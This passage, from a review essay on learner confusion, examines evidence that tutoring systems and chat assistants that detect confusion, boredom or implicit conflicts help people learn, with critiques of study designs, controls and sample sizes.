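| Engaged concentration | 26 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Confusion | 20 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| Boredom | 22 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |

The eight mixed studies of engaged concentration found a positive relationship in some analyses and none in others. Of the six mixed studies of confusion, three found both positive and negative relationships, and three found a negative relationship in some analyses and none in others.

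Counting studies this way gives a study of 30 people as much weight as a study of 1,000, and a small study can easily miss a real relationship. But Karumbaiah and colleagues also combined the results using two statistical models and reached the same overall conclusions.

*Examining the Relationship Between Confusion and Learning*, an undergraduate thesis by McWeeney, Wong and Mills (2021), combined 20 correlations from nine papers. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.55, with an average of 0.08, too close to zero to count as a relationship. The average is not very informative, because the individual results point in opposite directions. It would be more useful to know how the studies in which confusion went with learning differed from those in which it didn't.

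### Brief and prolonged confusion

One likely difference is how long the confusion lasts. Karumbaiah and colleagues describe a study in which Lee and colleagues divided records of students learning to program into 20-second clips. Confusion counted as resolved if at least two clips without confusion followed it, and as prolonged if it lasted at least three clips. Students with more resolved confusion learned more, and those with more prolonged confusion learned less. Liu and colleagues similarly found that brief episodes of confusion and frustration were associated with larger gains in mathematics.

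Lee classes confusion as prolonged after only a minute. If confusion fades as quickly as it did in the science-game study, around two in five episodes would last at least that long, so prolonged confusion may be fairly common. The definition of resolved confusion is also broad. It can include students who give up and move on to something easier, because they stop looking confused too.

D'Mello and Graesser measured resolution more directly. They asked people to work out why a household device had failed, for instance why the bolt of a lock doesn't move when the key turns. Afterwards, the participants watched videos of their own faces and continuously rated how confused they had been. Some people's confusion rose and then fell, while others' kept rising. Those whose confusion fell did better on a later test of how the devices worked. This supports the idea of productive confusion, which the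 learner works through and resolves. But Denton and colleagues note that how well people resolved their confusion in this research varied with their scholastic aptitude, and stronger students would probably have done better on the test anyway.

### Laboratories and classrooms

Eight studies in the 39-paper review found a negative relationship between confusion and results in at least one analysis, and seven of these took place in classrooms. There were four positive relationships in classrooms and four in laboratories.

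The laboratory studies all used university students and usually lasted 30 to 45 minutes, ending with a test on the same material. Six of the classroom studies lasted one to five years and measured outcomes including course grades, standardised test results and college enrolment. Karumbaiah and colleagues suggest that confusion in a short laboratory task may pass quickly or matter little, and that older students may be better at resolving it alone. A 12-year-old who doesn't understand fractions in October may still be confused by them in March, when the class has moved on to algebra.

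The long studies may also be measuring how hard each student finds the subject. A student's average confusion over a year partly reflects that difficulty, so it would predict poor results even if the confusion itself did no harm.

### What correlations cannot show

It is also unclear whether engaged concentration causes learning. Absorption may help students learn, or students may become absorbed because they already understand the material and can make progress. Karumbaiah and colleagues point out that motivation could also increase both absorption and test scores. In some studies, engaged concentration predicted learning when the researchers analysed it alone, but not when they accounted for other states.

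The mixed results also give reason for caution. In one study, more absorbed students scored higher on an immediate test but not on a delayed one. In another, absorption was unrelated to learning while the software gave hints and explanations, but positively related after it stopped. The results were better for educational games, where five of seven studies found a positive relationship. Engaged concentration is a reasonable sign that a lesson is going well, and no study in the review linked it to worse results. But making a lesson more absorbing won't necessarily teach people more, and none of these studies concerns usage engagement.

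Confusion can be linked to more learning when researchers compare teaching methods, but to less learning when they compare students. *More confusion and frustration, better learning* (Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary problem solving with "erroneous examples", worked solutions that contain a mistake. The erroneous examples caused more confusion and frustration, and students learned more from them. Karumbaiah and colleagues report that, in this research, students who were more confused and frustrated tended to learn less. Both findings can be true, because a harder exercise may confuse everyone a little and teach everyone more, while the students it confuses most are still those who understand least. A designer who saw only the second finding might remove the more effective exercise.

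### Does confusion lead to frustration?

One argument for quick help is that a student who stays confused will become frustrated and then bored, as D'Mello and Graesser's model predicts. The evidence for the model is weaker than its popularity suggests.

*A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning* (Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues) reviewed 15 earlier studies of these sequences. Eight found that students moved from engaged concentration to confusion more often than expected by chance, and five of those came from D'Mello's group. Only that group's studies found the move from confusion to frustration. The group studied American undergraduates, mostly in laboratory sessions of about half an hour, whereas many of the other studies observed younger students in classrooms, often in the Philippines.

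Part of the disagreement came from a statistical mistake. The studies used a measure called L, which compares how often one state follows another with how often the second state occurs overall. Some researchers first deleted repeats, so that "confused, confused, frustrated" became "confused, frustrated". Suppose four states follow one another at random and each makes up 25% of the record. Once repeats are deleted, a confused student can move only to the other three states, so each of them comes next 33% of the time. L still compares this with 25%, so every transition looks more common than chance even though there is no pattern.

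Karumbaiah and colleagues corrected the method and reanalysed ten datasets from varied settings. The results did not match the model, and they recommend looking more closely at cultural differences. A tutor therefore shouldn't step in at every sign of confusion on the assumption that boredom will follow. The finding doesn't affect the evidence that resolved confusion goes with learning, because that evidence rests on test scores.

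### Practising with GPT-4

A chat assistant can remove difficulty more completely than the older tutors could, because it will usually give the whole answer on request. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested the effects of this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students used an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a version that had information from teachers about the problems and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A control group practised without AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

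The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%, compared with the control group. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the control group. Those who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same as the control group, despite their much higher practice scores.

Because the researchers assigned the practice conditions, these results are much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation between confusion and grades. They show that help can improve the work a student hands in while reducing what the student can do alone. They don't show that students learned less because they were less confused, since the experiment did not track confusion. Students who copied answers also got less practice at calculating, and some of GPT-4's answers were wrong. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes but give students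 more reason to copy.

### Wanting to learn and wanting a task done

How an assistant should respond to confusion depends on what the user wants. Someone revising for a probability exam needs to be able to solve the next card problem without help, while someone settling an argument during a card game needs only the figure of 1 in 221. Confusion only hinders the second person, and an assistant that answers with a question about a five-card pack wastes their time.

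With the person who is revising, the assistant should aim for confusion that gets resolved, so it should leave them some of the work and make sure they finish it. Lehman describes a sequence that VanLehn and colleagues recommended after studying human tutors. The tutor first asks the student to reason towards a solution, then asks them to explain it, and supplies the answer only if they can't reach one. The assistant could then set a new problem, such as finding the chance of drawing two hearts in a row, because a correct answer is better evidence of understanding than "ok, got it".

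Lehman asked 105 undergraduates to rate, on a scale from 1 to 6, what would help when they were confused. They gave the highest ratings to more information (5.15), feedback on their answers (4.88) and the correct answer (4.82). Expert human tutors also responded to confusion most often with direct instruction. But a student's wish for the answer is poor evidence that getting it straight away will help them learn, as the exam scores in Turkey show.

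An assistant also doesn't need to say false things to create confusion, as the characters in the contradiction experiments did. The students in those experiments received corrections before they went home, but a chat user can close the window at any time and keep the false belief. The one-ace pack produces a contradiction without deception, as do breakdown scenarios and worked solutions that the assistant says contain a mistake.

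An assistant often can't tell from a request whether a person wants to learn or just to get something done. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula may need it once or may have to write similar formulas every week. A formula with a short explanation is all the one-time user needs, and the weekly user loses little by getting it, provided that the assistant also offers to let them try the next one themselves.

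## Do systems that respond to these states help people more?

Detecting confusion is useful to a tutor only if students learn more than they would from the same tutor without the detector. Researchers have tested this in tutoring systems for more than a decade and have recently begun testing it in assistants built on language models. The results are mixed, and most of the trials are small. Many also compare a system that detects users' states with one that gives less help, so a better result doesn't show that the detector was responsible.

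### Extra help and well-timed help

Suppose students score 50% on a test after using an ordinary tutor, and 60% after using a version that gives ten extra explanations, each triggered by a sign of confusion. The timing may have produced the gain, or ten extra explanations may help whenever they come. To find out, researchers can add a third group that gets ten extra explanations at random moments. If that group also scores 60%, the designers could schedule the explanations with a timer instead of detecting confusion. If it scores 51%, most of the gain came from the timing.

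In their review of affect-sensitive tutors, D'Mello and colleagues describe an experiment by Strain, Azevedo and D'Mello in which learners heard a heartbeat, supposedly their own, during a difficult task. They learned more than people who heard nothing, and a resting heartbeat worked just as well as a fast one. Without the resting heartbeat as a control, it would have been easy to conclude wrongly that the sound of a racing heart helped by making learners more alert.

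A detector also has only a modest advantage over random timing, because some randomly timed explanations reach confused students by luck. If students are confused 17% of the time, as in the AutoTutor studies, about 17% of random explanations will reach a confused student, compared with 32% of those triggered by the hypothetical detector. An extra 15 well-timed explanations in every hundred are unlikely to change test scores much.

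UNC-ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor, is one of the few systems researchers have tested against random timing. Forbes-Riley and Litman randomly assigned 72 learners to three groups. One group got an extra explanation after answers the tutor judged correct but uncertain. Another got the same kind of explanation after randomly chosen answers, and the third got none. The tutor explained difficult content through follow-up questions and easier content by restating the correct information in more detail.

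The learners whose explanations followed uncertain answers did slightly better than the other two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 24 people in each group, a difference would have to be nearly d = 0.6 to reach significance, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The detector also missed many uncertain answers, so the tutor had fewer chances to respond.

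Forbes-Riley and Litman found that students who received more of these responses tended to learn more, and concluded that the approach has merit. But the correlation is weak support, because a student could get a response only after a correct answer. Students who answered more questions correctly had more chances to get one, and would probably have done well on the final test anyway.

### Encouragement and calls for attention

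Researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to use either Affective AutoTutor or the original AutoTutor for two 30-minute sessions. Learners who began with little knowledge of the subject learned more with the affective version, but only in the second session. *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor* reports that this benefit appeared particularly at deeper levels of comprehension. More knowledgeable learners learned no more with the affective version than with the original, and in the first session they learned less.

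Both versions adapted their teaching to what the learner seemed to know. The affective version added sympathetic and encouraging messages, with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. To a mildly bored learner it might say, "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes", and promise to help them get through it. It did not give a confused learner a different explanation, so the trial tests whether well-timed encouragement helps, but not whether detecting confusion can help a tutor explain physics better.

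The study also had no group that received encouragement at random. The detector was right only about half the time, so many learners must have received sympathy for feelings they didn't have. Beginners may benefit from occasionally hearing that the material is hard, whatever they feel at that moment, while people who know the subject may find the remark irritating or a waste of time. If that explains the results, the tutor could use a short test of prior knowledge to decide whom to encourage, without a camera or a posture sensor.

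GazeTutor told learners to pay attention when they looked away, and repeated what they had missed. In a trial, 48 learners studied four biology topics, some with this version and some with one that ignored their gaze. They did better on questions that required deep reasoning when the tutor responded to their gaze. Learners with high scholastic aptitude gained substantially and those with average aptitude gained a little, but those with low aptitude learned somewhat less.

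Repetition could explain the benefit, because only the gaze-sensitive version repeated material. A control that repeated the same amount at random would have settled this. We can only guess why the weaker learners did worse. Perhaps they had looked away because they didn't understand, in which case hearing the same explanation again wouldn't have helped much.

D'Mello and colleagues conclude from trials like these that the effect of a response almost always depends on the learner or the lesson, and that tutors should stop treating everyone alike. This is plausible, since beginners and experts need different things, but chance can also produce such patterns. If a small trial finds no overall effect and the researchers then compare beginners with experts, girls with boys, and early sessions with late ones, some group will probably appear to have benefited.

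In a trial by Burleson and Picard, 61 children aged 11 to 13 worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with an animated character on the screen. For some children, sensors tracked their expressions and posture, and the character imitated them four seconds later. For others, the character played back typical movements recorded from earlier participants. This playback is a good control because the character moves just as much, but not in response to the child. The character also gave either emotional support or advice about the task.

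Neither imitation nor emotional support had a significant effect on perseverance, frustration, motivation or the other outcomes. When the researchers looked at girls separately, those who received both imitation and emotional support reported less frustration than those who received only one. But each of these groups had only seven or eight children, and D'Mello and colleagues call for a larger trial.

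### Helping everyone without a detector

Some ways of dealing with boredom don't require detecting it. D'Mello and colleagues describe an experiment by Strain and D'Mello in which 93 people spent 45 minutes studying the US Constitution and Bill of Rights. The researchers asked one group to imagine applying for a job as a copy-editor at a powerful law firm and to check the text for errors. A second group checked for errors without imagining the job, and a third only studied the text.

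The people who imagined the job scored higher on knowledge tests than the other two groups, and they reported less confusion and frustration than people who only looked for errors. A second experiment with 138 people also found benefits for learning and engagement. The researchers gave everyone in a group the same instruction, whether or not they were bored.

This standard is hard to meet for a system that uses a detector. If a response is quick and harmless, the designer can give it to everyone, including bored people a detector would miss. Detection is more likely to be worthwhile when a response helps some people and harms others, or takes so long that people would object to getting it constantly. Long explanations fit that description, but UNC-ITSPOKE provides only weak evidence that they are more effective when the system detects uncertainty.

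### Timing help from a language model

A language model can explain whatever the user is stuck on, whereas older tutoring software relied mainly on material written in advance. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations work better when they are timed to signs of mental strain. In the study, 32 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works, by choosing from five options. Electrodes on two fingers measured how well the skin conducted electricity, which changes with arousal, and software recorded hesitations and changes of direction in mouse movements. When the strain estimated from these signals crossed a threshold, a pop-up offered help. People who accepted could select any part of the question, and a small language model explained it.

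Everyone answered 20 questions to calibrate the system, then three more sets of 20 in random order, each with different rules for adjusting the threshold. In the well-timed version, the threshold fell sharply if someone got a question wrong without an offer of help, and rose sharply if someone declined help and answered correctly. The mistimed version reversed these rules, and the random version moved the threshold arbitrarily.

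| Set of 20 questions | Correct answers | Average offers of help | Average offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 41% | – | – |
| Mistimed help | 51% | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| Randomly adjusted help | 55% | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| Well-timed help | 62% | 14.0 | 9.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 21%, which is the difference in percentage points between accuracy with well-timed help and accuracy on the calibration questions. But accuracy with random adjustment was also 14 points higher than on the calibration questions, so well-timed help beat randomly timed help by about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 2 to 12.

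Even the 7 points may not come entirely from timing, because people accepted about three more explanations in the well-timed version. The number of offers also varied far more between people in the two control versions, probably because the threshold had drifted so far that some people got an offer on nearly every question and others got almost none. A better control would give each person the same number of offers in every version and vary only their timing.

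The system also had information that a chat assistant usually lacks: which questions would be hard and, after each one, whether the person had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues did not test a version that used this information without the sensors, so the skin and mouse measurements may have contributed little.

The study also doesn't show that anyone learned more, because participants could read explanations while choosing their answers and took no later test without help. Help can raise scores during practice and lower them afterwards, as the experiment with GPT-4 in Turkey showed. Some participants had started to rely on the offers. One said "I kept waiting for it" about a set in which help sometimes failed to appear.

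People rated the well-timed version as more efficient, more dependable and more concerned with their interests. *Does It Affect You?* (Kraus, Betancourt and Minker, 2022) reported that detection had nearly the opposite effect on opinions of a robot tutor. In the study, 37 students had to work out the rule that divided a set of shapes into two groups. In one round, the robot stepped in when a camera detected brow or eyelid movements associated with confusion or frustration. In the other, it stepped in at one of three preset times, chosen at random. Students trusted the robot less when it used the detector.

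The robot's behaviour ranged from waiting for a request to giving the answer and selecting it on the screen. Students who automatically got the answer found the robot harder to understand when it relied on their faces, but they also tended to report concentrating more. Kraus and colleagues suggest that they may have checked the answers more carefully because they trusted the robot less. That group had only about nine students, and the study measured opinions rather than learning. Liu's system may have made a better impression because it asked before explaining and considered whether people's answers were right.

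### Choosing what to explain

An assistant can also use signs of confusion to decide what to talk about. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), 36 people read two short passages while wearing glasses that recorded the page and the direction of their gaze. A language model noted what they were looking at every half-second, then searched the record for words they had dwelt on, sentences they had reread and parts they had skipped. For one passage, a voice assistant then discussed whatever seemed to have caused trouble. For the other, the assistant had no gaze data and inferred from the text alone what a reader would find hard.

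This comparison is stronger than most because people had a conversation about likely difficulties in both cases. The researchers tested three facts per passage, and readers recalled 96.3% correctly (104 of 108 answers) after using the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% (96 of 108) after using the other. Scores were also higher with the gaze-aware assistant for defining terms (83.3% versus 77.8%) and understanding concepts (51.9% versus 49.1%), but neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

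The recall result (p = 0.019) is modest evidence that gaze data helped people remember facts. It would narrowly miss the cut-off of about 0.017 under a strict correction for running three tests. There is no clear sign that the data helped people understand the passages better, and they rated their improvement in understanding similarly with both assistants.

The gaze-aware assistant saved people some effort. They spoke an average of 57 words to it, compared with 83 to the other assistant, and several said it had found exactly the terms they were stuck on. But it often misclassified careful reading as difficulty. One participant complained that it had flagged passages they had reread, although "those were the parts I understood the best". On harder texts, readers no longer rated the gaze-based analysis as more accurate than the text-based one, probably because the parts of a hard text that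 trouble most people are easy to predict.

Danry and colleagues originally planned to interrupt people as they read. In early sessions the interruptions frustrated readers, even when the assistant had correctly identified a difficulty, so the team moved the conversation to the end. Their results therefore don't apply to an assistant that interrupts people while they read. Researchers could test whether a reader's own gaze matters by giving the assistant a record of someone else's gaze for the same passage. If readers did equally well with it, the benefit would have come from knowing where people in general get stuck.

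### A tutor that responds to emotions

*MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics tutor that estimates a student's emotion from typed messages and a webcam. The tutor tries to motivate students whose emotion appears negative and to challenge those who seem positive. The paper reports "a massive 23 point performance gain", but this measures how often a computer program rated the tutor's replies above reference replies.

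With LearnLM, the strongest of the language models tested, the program preferred 82% of the tutor's replies when the tutor took account of emotion and 59% when it did not. With a longer prompt that gave more detailed teaching instructions, the figure was 46% in both cases. Good general instructions may make instructions about emotion unnecessary, although it is odd that the longer prompt lowered both scores.

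The researchers also tested a smaller model with the emotional information but no advice about how to use it. Its score fell from 28% to 21% with the simple prompt and from 33% to 12% with the longer one. When they added advice to motivate bored students and challenge engaged ones, the scores rose to 37% and 35%. The emotional information seems to be of little use to this model without advice on how to respond. They didn't test the advice alone, however, so it may have produced the whole improvement.

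In a separate study, 30 people worked on one problem in geometry and one in probability, with the emotional responses switched on for one of the two problems. They generally rated the tutor higher when the responses were on, and their positive facial expressions lasted slightly longer, 1.14 seconds on average instead of 0.93. They also took a six-question test before and after the two sessions, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so the study gives no evidence about learning.

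According to participants, who later corrected the tutor's record of their emotions, it was right 60% of the time. It recognised 98% of negative emotions but only 15% of neutral ones. Together with the other error rates in the paper, this implies that it labelled roughly four in five messages as negative. Such a tutor encourages almost everyone, so participants may have preferred it simply because it was encouraging.

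Tests with newer models are no more conclusive. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026) tests the effect of giving information about students' facial expressions to tutors based on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human evaluators generally judged the teaching about as good with this information as without it, and sometimes preferred the teaching that used it. These ratings of the tutors' replies don't measure what students learned.

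### Learning more and liking it more

The trials of AutoTutor, UNC-ITSPOKE, GazeTutor and the gaze-aware reading assistant tested what people had learned. The survey study measured how well people answered while help was available, and the published results for MathBuddy and the robot consist mainly of ratings and facial expressions. Ratings are useful because people may abandon a tutor they dislike, but they are a poor substitute for a test. D'Mello and colleagues mention a trial in which 80 learners used a tutor that inferred their feelings from how long they took and how many steps they needed. The learners preferred it to the ordinary version but learned no more.

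*Evaluating Recent Advances in Affective Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Fernández-Herrero, 2024) reviews 30 recent studies and finds the same pattern in several of them. One study compared two versions of a program with 85 students aged 6 to 18. Both versions chose material to suit each student's achievement, and one also took account of emotions. Students using that version were more engaged and less bored, but their academic performance was not significantly better. Another system used brain signals to choose videos or additional material for people learning English. They were more satisfied than people who watched a standard lecture, but there was no significant difference in learning.

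Other studies in the review found that students learned more, but many changed several things at once. EasyLogic, a programming tutor, combined emotion recognition with game elements, and its developers compared it with ordinary classroom teaching. ATTENDEE gave feedback and supplementary material to students who looked confused or distracted, while the control group only watched the videos. Students might have done just as well with the game elements or the supplementary material alone.

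A few comparisons were closer. MathSpring-COVES used students' faces to help choose the difficulty of mathematics problems. Students did better with it than with an older method based on their effort, but only 22 took part. In a trial of a language tutor, 20 learners received feedback adapted to their anxiety and 60 received fixed feedback. The adapted feedback reduced anxiety more and led to greater learning, though emotional support from an animated character helped whether or not it was adapted. These results are promising, but the review did not assess the quality of the studies or calculate their average effect.

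### How large is the benefit likely to be?

The evidence about tutoring systems as a whole is better. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025) combines 18 studies of 11 systems in American schools and finds an average effect of 0.27 on a measure very similar to d. The analysis doesn't separate systems that respond to emotions from those that don't, but adding an emotion detector to a system that already works will probably have a smaller effect than the entire system does.

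A trial needs about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (d = 0.2), and nearly 1,600 per group for d = 0.1. Trials in which everyone uses both versions can use fewer people, but most of those described here had under 100 participants in total. Their non-significant results therefore don't show that detection is useless. A significant benefit in a trial this small is probably an overestimate, because only a large difference would have reached significance.

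The recent studies of language models are no larger than the old tutoring trials, and often smaller. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* (2025) states that large-scale evidence on how language-model tutors affect students' emotions is scarce. Companies with millions of users could run much larger trials without special equipment. An assistant could offer two groups of consenting learners the same number of extra explanations, one group when they seemed confused and the other at random moments. A week later, both groups would solve new problems without help.

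## Can a chat assistant tell from text that its user is confused?

A trial like that would work only if the assistant could tell from typed messages which learners were confused. A tutoring system has the right answer to each problem it sets, along with activity logs and sometimes a camera. A chat assistant usually has only the user's words, and many questions people bring to it, such as how to word a difficult email, have no single right answer to check a reply against.

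*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who are typing also can't nod, look puzzled or interrupt halfway through an explanation, and that a comment takes more effort to type than to speak. A confused user therefore has to notice the problem, put it into words and decide that it is worth typing. But the resulting message can be more useful than a frown, as when "Why 51 and not 52?" shows the assistant exactly which step of the card problem confused the user.

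### Repeating, rephrasing and asking again

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) lists several ways people try to repair a conversation with a chatbot when understanding fails. They may rephrase the request, correct the assistant ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python") or start the conversation again. These repairs are signs that something failed, but not necessarily that the user is confused. In the JavaScript example, the assistant misunderstood the request.

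In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman looked for two signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations about money and health. Users in the United States had these conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025, and had agreed to share them for payment.

One sign was a repeated prompt. A program reduced each message to its main words and compared it with every earlier message from the same user in that conversation. It calculated three scores from 0 to 1:

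- how closely the two strings of letters match
- the number of words the messages share, divided by the number of different words in both together
- the share of the shorter message's words that also appear in the other, multiplied by 0.85

If the highest score was at least 0.72, the message counted as a repeat. The program ignored greetings, thanks and simple agreement.

Suppose a user asks, "What is the chance of drawing two aces?" and later types, "chance of two aces?" All the main words of the shorter message appear in the original, so the score is 0.85 and the message counts as a repeat. But "What is the chance of drawing two kings?" also counts as a repeat, with a score of about 0.8, although the user has probably understood the answer and moved on to a new problem. "I still don't see why it's 51" doesn't count, because it shares no main words with the original question.

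A message like that last one might be detected by the other sign, an explicit statement that the assistant's answer is hard to understand, such as "I don't get your answer". Wang, Bilal and Zaman trained a small language model to distinguish these statements from questions about the subject itself, such as "what does this term mean". It scored 0.971 out of 1 on examples held back from training. That probably overstates its accuracy on real messages, because GPT-5.5 wrote 78% of the examples of misunderstanding, and invented complaints tend to be clearer than real ones.

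The researchers then calculated how the odds of each sign varied with what the user was trying to do. An odds ratio above 1 means that the sign was more common in conversations with that purpose than in others, after adjusting for the topic, the product and the style of the messages:

| Purpose of the conversation | Repeated prompt, finance | Repeated prompt, health | Stated misunderstanding, finance | Stated misunderstanding, health |
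|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 0.99 | 2.57 | 1.31 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| Looking up a specific fact | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

If 5% of other finance conversations contained a statement of misunderstanding, an odds ratio of 2.57 would mean that about 12% of learning conversations did. The overall pattern is what one would expect if the signs reflect real difficulty, since people who are learning something have more to be confused about than people looking up an interest rate. Conversation length could also explain the pattern, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to repeat a prompt, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of messages.

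### Long answers and difficult words

These conversations give little reason for an assistant to expect confusion after a long or difficult answer. The odds of a repeated prompt were roughly a quarter lower for every extra 100 words in the answer. A standard readability score, based on word and sentence length, had no significant relationship with repetition, but answers that scored as easier to read were followed by slightly more statements of misunderstanding.

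Combinations of features were more informative. In the finance conversations, longer answers were associated with less misunderstanding when nouns, verbs and adjectives made up a small share of their words, but with more misunderstanding when that share was large. Extra length may help when it is used for explanation and hurt when it adds more facts. Among short answers in both finance and health, a varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated prompts, and this advantage shrank as answers grew longer.

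These are correlations, and people who ask for long answers may differ from those who ask for short ones. Gemini users also had about four times the odds of repeating a prompt that ChatGPT users had, even after the adjustments. Users chose their product, so this doesn't show that Gemini is harder to understand, but a detector tuned on one product could easily give too many alarms on another.

The study also differs from the tutoring research because it has no labels of confusion. Nobody asked the users how they felt, and Wang, Bilal and Zaman call the two signs indicators of difficulty, not measures of it. They cite earlier research in which people restated requests even though a virtual assistant had apparently understood them. Neither sign detects users who are confused but don't say so.

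### Users who stop writing

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbot conversations go wrong without the user complaining. They had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the WildChat collection. It labeled 62,557 of them as involving some kind of failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed.

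The most common type of hidden failure was the "walkaway", a conversation that ends with the user's problem unresolved but without the user saying so (definition reprinted in *A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026). Another common type was a confident wrong answer accepted by a user who, like the one who squares 4/52, is wrong but not confused.

In 63% of the conversations behind the 79% figure, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer. Among conversations with more than one message, half of the failures were invisible. That share is a better guide to how often people stay silent when they could object.

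The labels are also uncertain. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed well on which conversations had failed, with a kappa of 0.84, but both worked from the same short list of signals already extracted by models. When they read the conversations themselves, kappa fell to 0.62.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so no one could have complained about them. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether users have become more or less likely to mention failures.

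Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can run the code and see that it doesn't work, whereas someone who asks about a pension may never find out that the explanation was wrong. A lack of complaints is therefore the weakest evidence of success in subjects where users can't check the answer.

### What people say they felt

A language model can look for subtler clues than a repeated phrase. In *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues*, three models labelled the emotions in 16,986 turns between 261 undergraduates and an AI programming tutor. They often found confusion and curiosity, and frustration less often. The abstract says students "report" mildly positive feelings, but the models assigned those ratings.

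The closest test against people's own reports comes from social media. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it as neutral. Five language models and six people then labelled every post. Three of the six shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The table gives averages across the emotions:

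| Who labelled the posts | Share of their labels that matched the author's | Share of the author's labels they found |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 38% | 50% |
| People similar to the author | 38% | 29% |
| People different from the author | 36% | 24% |

The models found more of the emotions than people did, but their labels were no more likely to be right. Agreement between outside judges and the posts' writers, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now. Newer ones may do better, but they can't recover what the text leaves out. One writer labelled their post introducing a pet dove with love, excitement and optimism, and little in the wording separated these from other pleasant feelings.

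Confusion was among the emotions that outside judges recognised when the writer expressed it openly, usually with a direct question. A direct question stands out on social media, but it is a weaker sign of confusion in chat, where almost every message is a question or a request. Someone who asks "How does compound interest work?" may be lost or merely curious. To measure accuracy in chat, researchers would have to ask users how confused they were just after they sent a message, as some tutoring studies have done with students.

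### Requests that don't fit together

An assistant can detect some problems only by comparing a message with what the user said earlier. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) tested whether language models can detect one kind, the implicit conflict. This is a new requirement that is incompatible with an earlier one that still holds, where the user gives no sign of having changed their mind. In the paper's example, a user asks for a trip for "my wife and kids" and later requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user may have arranged a babysitter or forgotten about the children, so the assistant should ask.

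The researchers tested 16 models in two ways. They first let each model reply normally, and another model judged whether the reply recognised the conflict. They then asked each model to classify the user's message as normal, as an open change of mind or as an implicit conflict. The figures show the share of conflicts that the models recognised:

| Model | When replying | When classifying |
|---|---|---|
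| Kimi K2.6 | 31.67% | 53.33% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 31.67% | 41.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.33% | 40.00% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.00% | 11.67% |
| Average of all 16 | 19.79% | 25.00% |

On average, the models recognised between a fifth and a quarter of the conflicts. Telling them what to look for helped some models a lot, but GPT-5.5 did much worse. When models missed a conflict, they usually classed the message as normal. The set was preliminary and small, and the scores are consistent with a total of about 60 conflicts, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

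The text did contain the clues. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, on 2,487 purpose-made conversations, it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark. Part of the problem may therefore be that developers train assistants to carry out the latest request, not to compare it with earlier ones.

An implicit conflict between requests differs from confusion because the user may feel quite sure of both. Similarly, someone might say that the first ace stays out of the pack and then multiply 4/52 by 4/52. The second message doesn't sound doubtful, but comparing it with the first reveals the mistake.

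### What users add when they object

If a model could work out for itself what was wrong with an answer, it would have less need to know how the user had reacted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this with 1,000 examples from real conversations in which users had repeated a request, corrected the assistant, told it that it was wrong or asked whether it was sure. Two models revised the original answers, once with the user's comment and once without it. A stronger model then judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem that the user had raised:

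| Model revising the answer | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 26% | 53% |

The comparison favours the revisions that used the comment, because the judge checked whether they had dealt with that comment. The judging was also unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.24 against a human annotator on a sample of 63 real cases.

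A second experiment avoids much of this difficulty. The researchers took good answers and planted an error in each, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. They therefore knew the right correction, and the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.81. The larger model fixed 86.3% of these errors without a comment and 95.6% with one that explained the correction.

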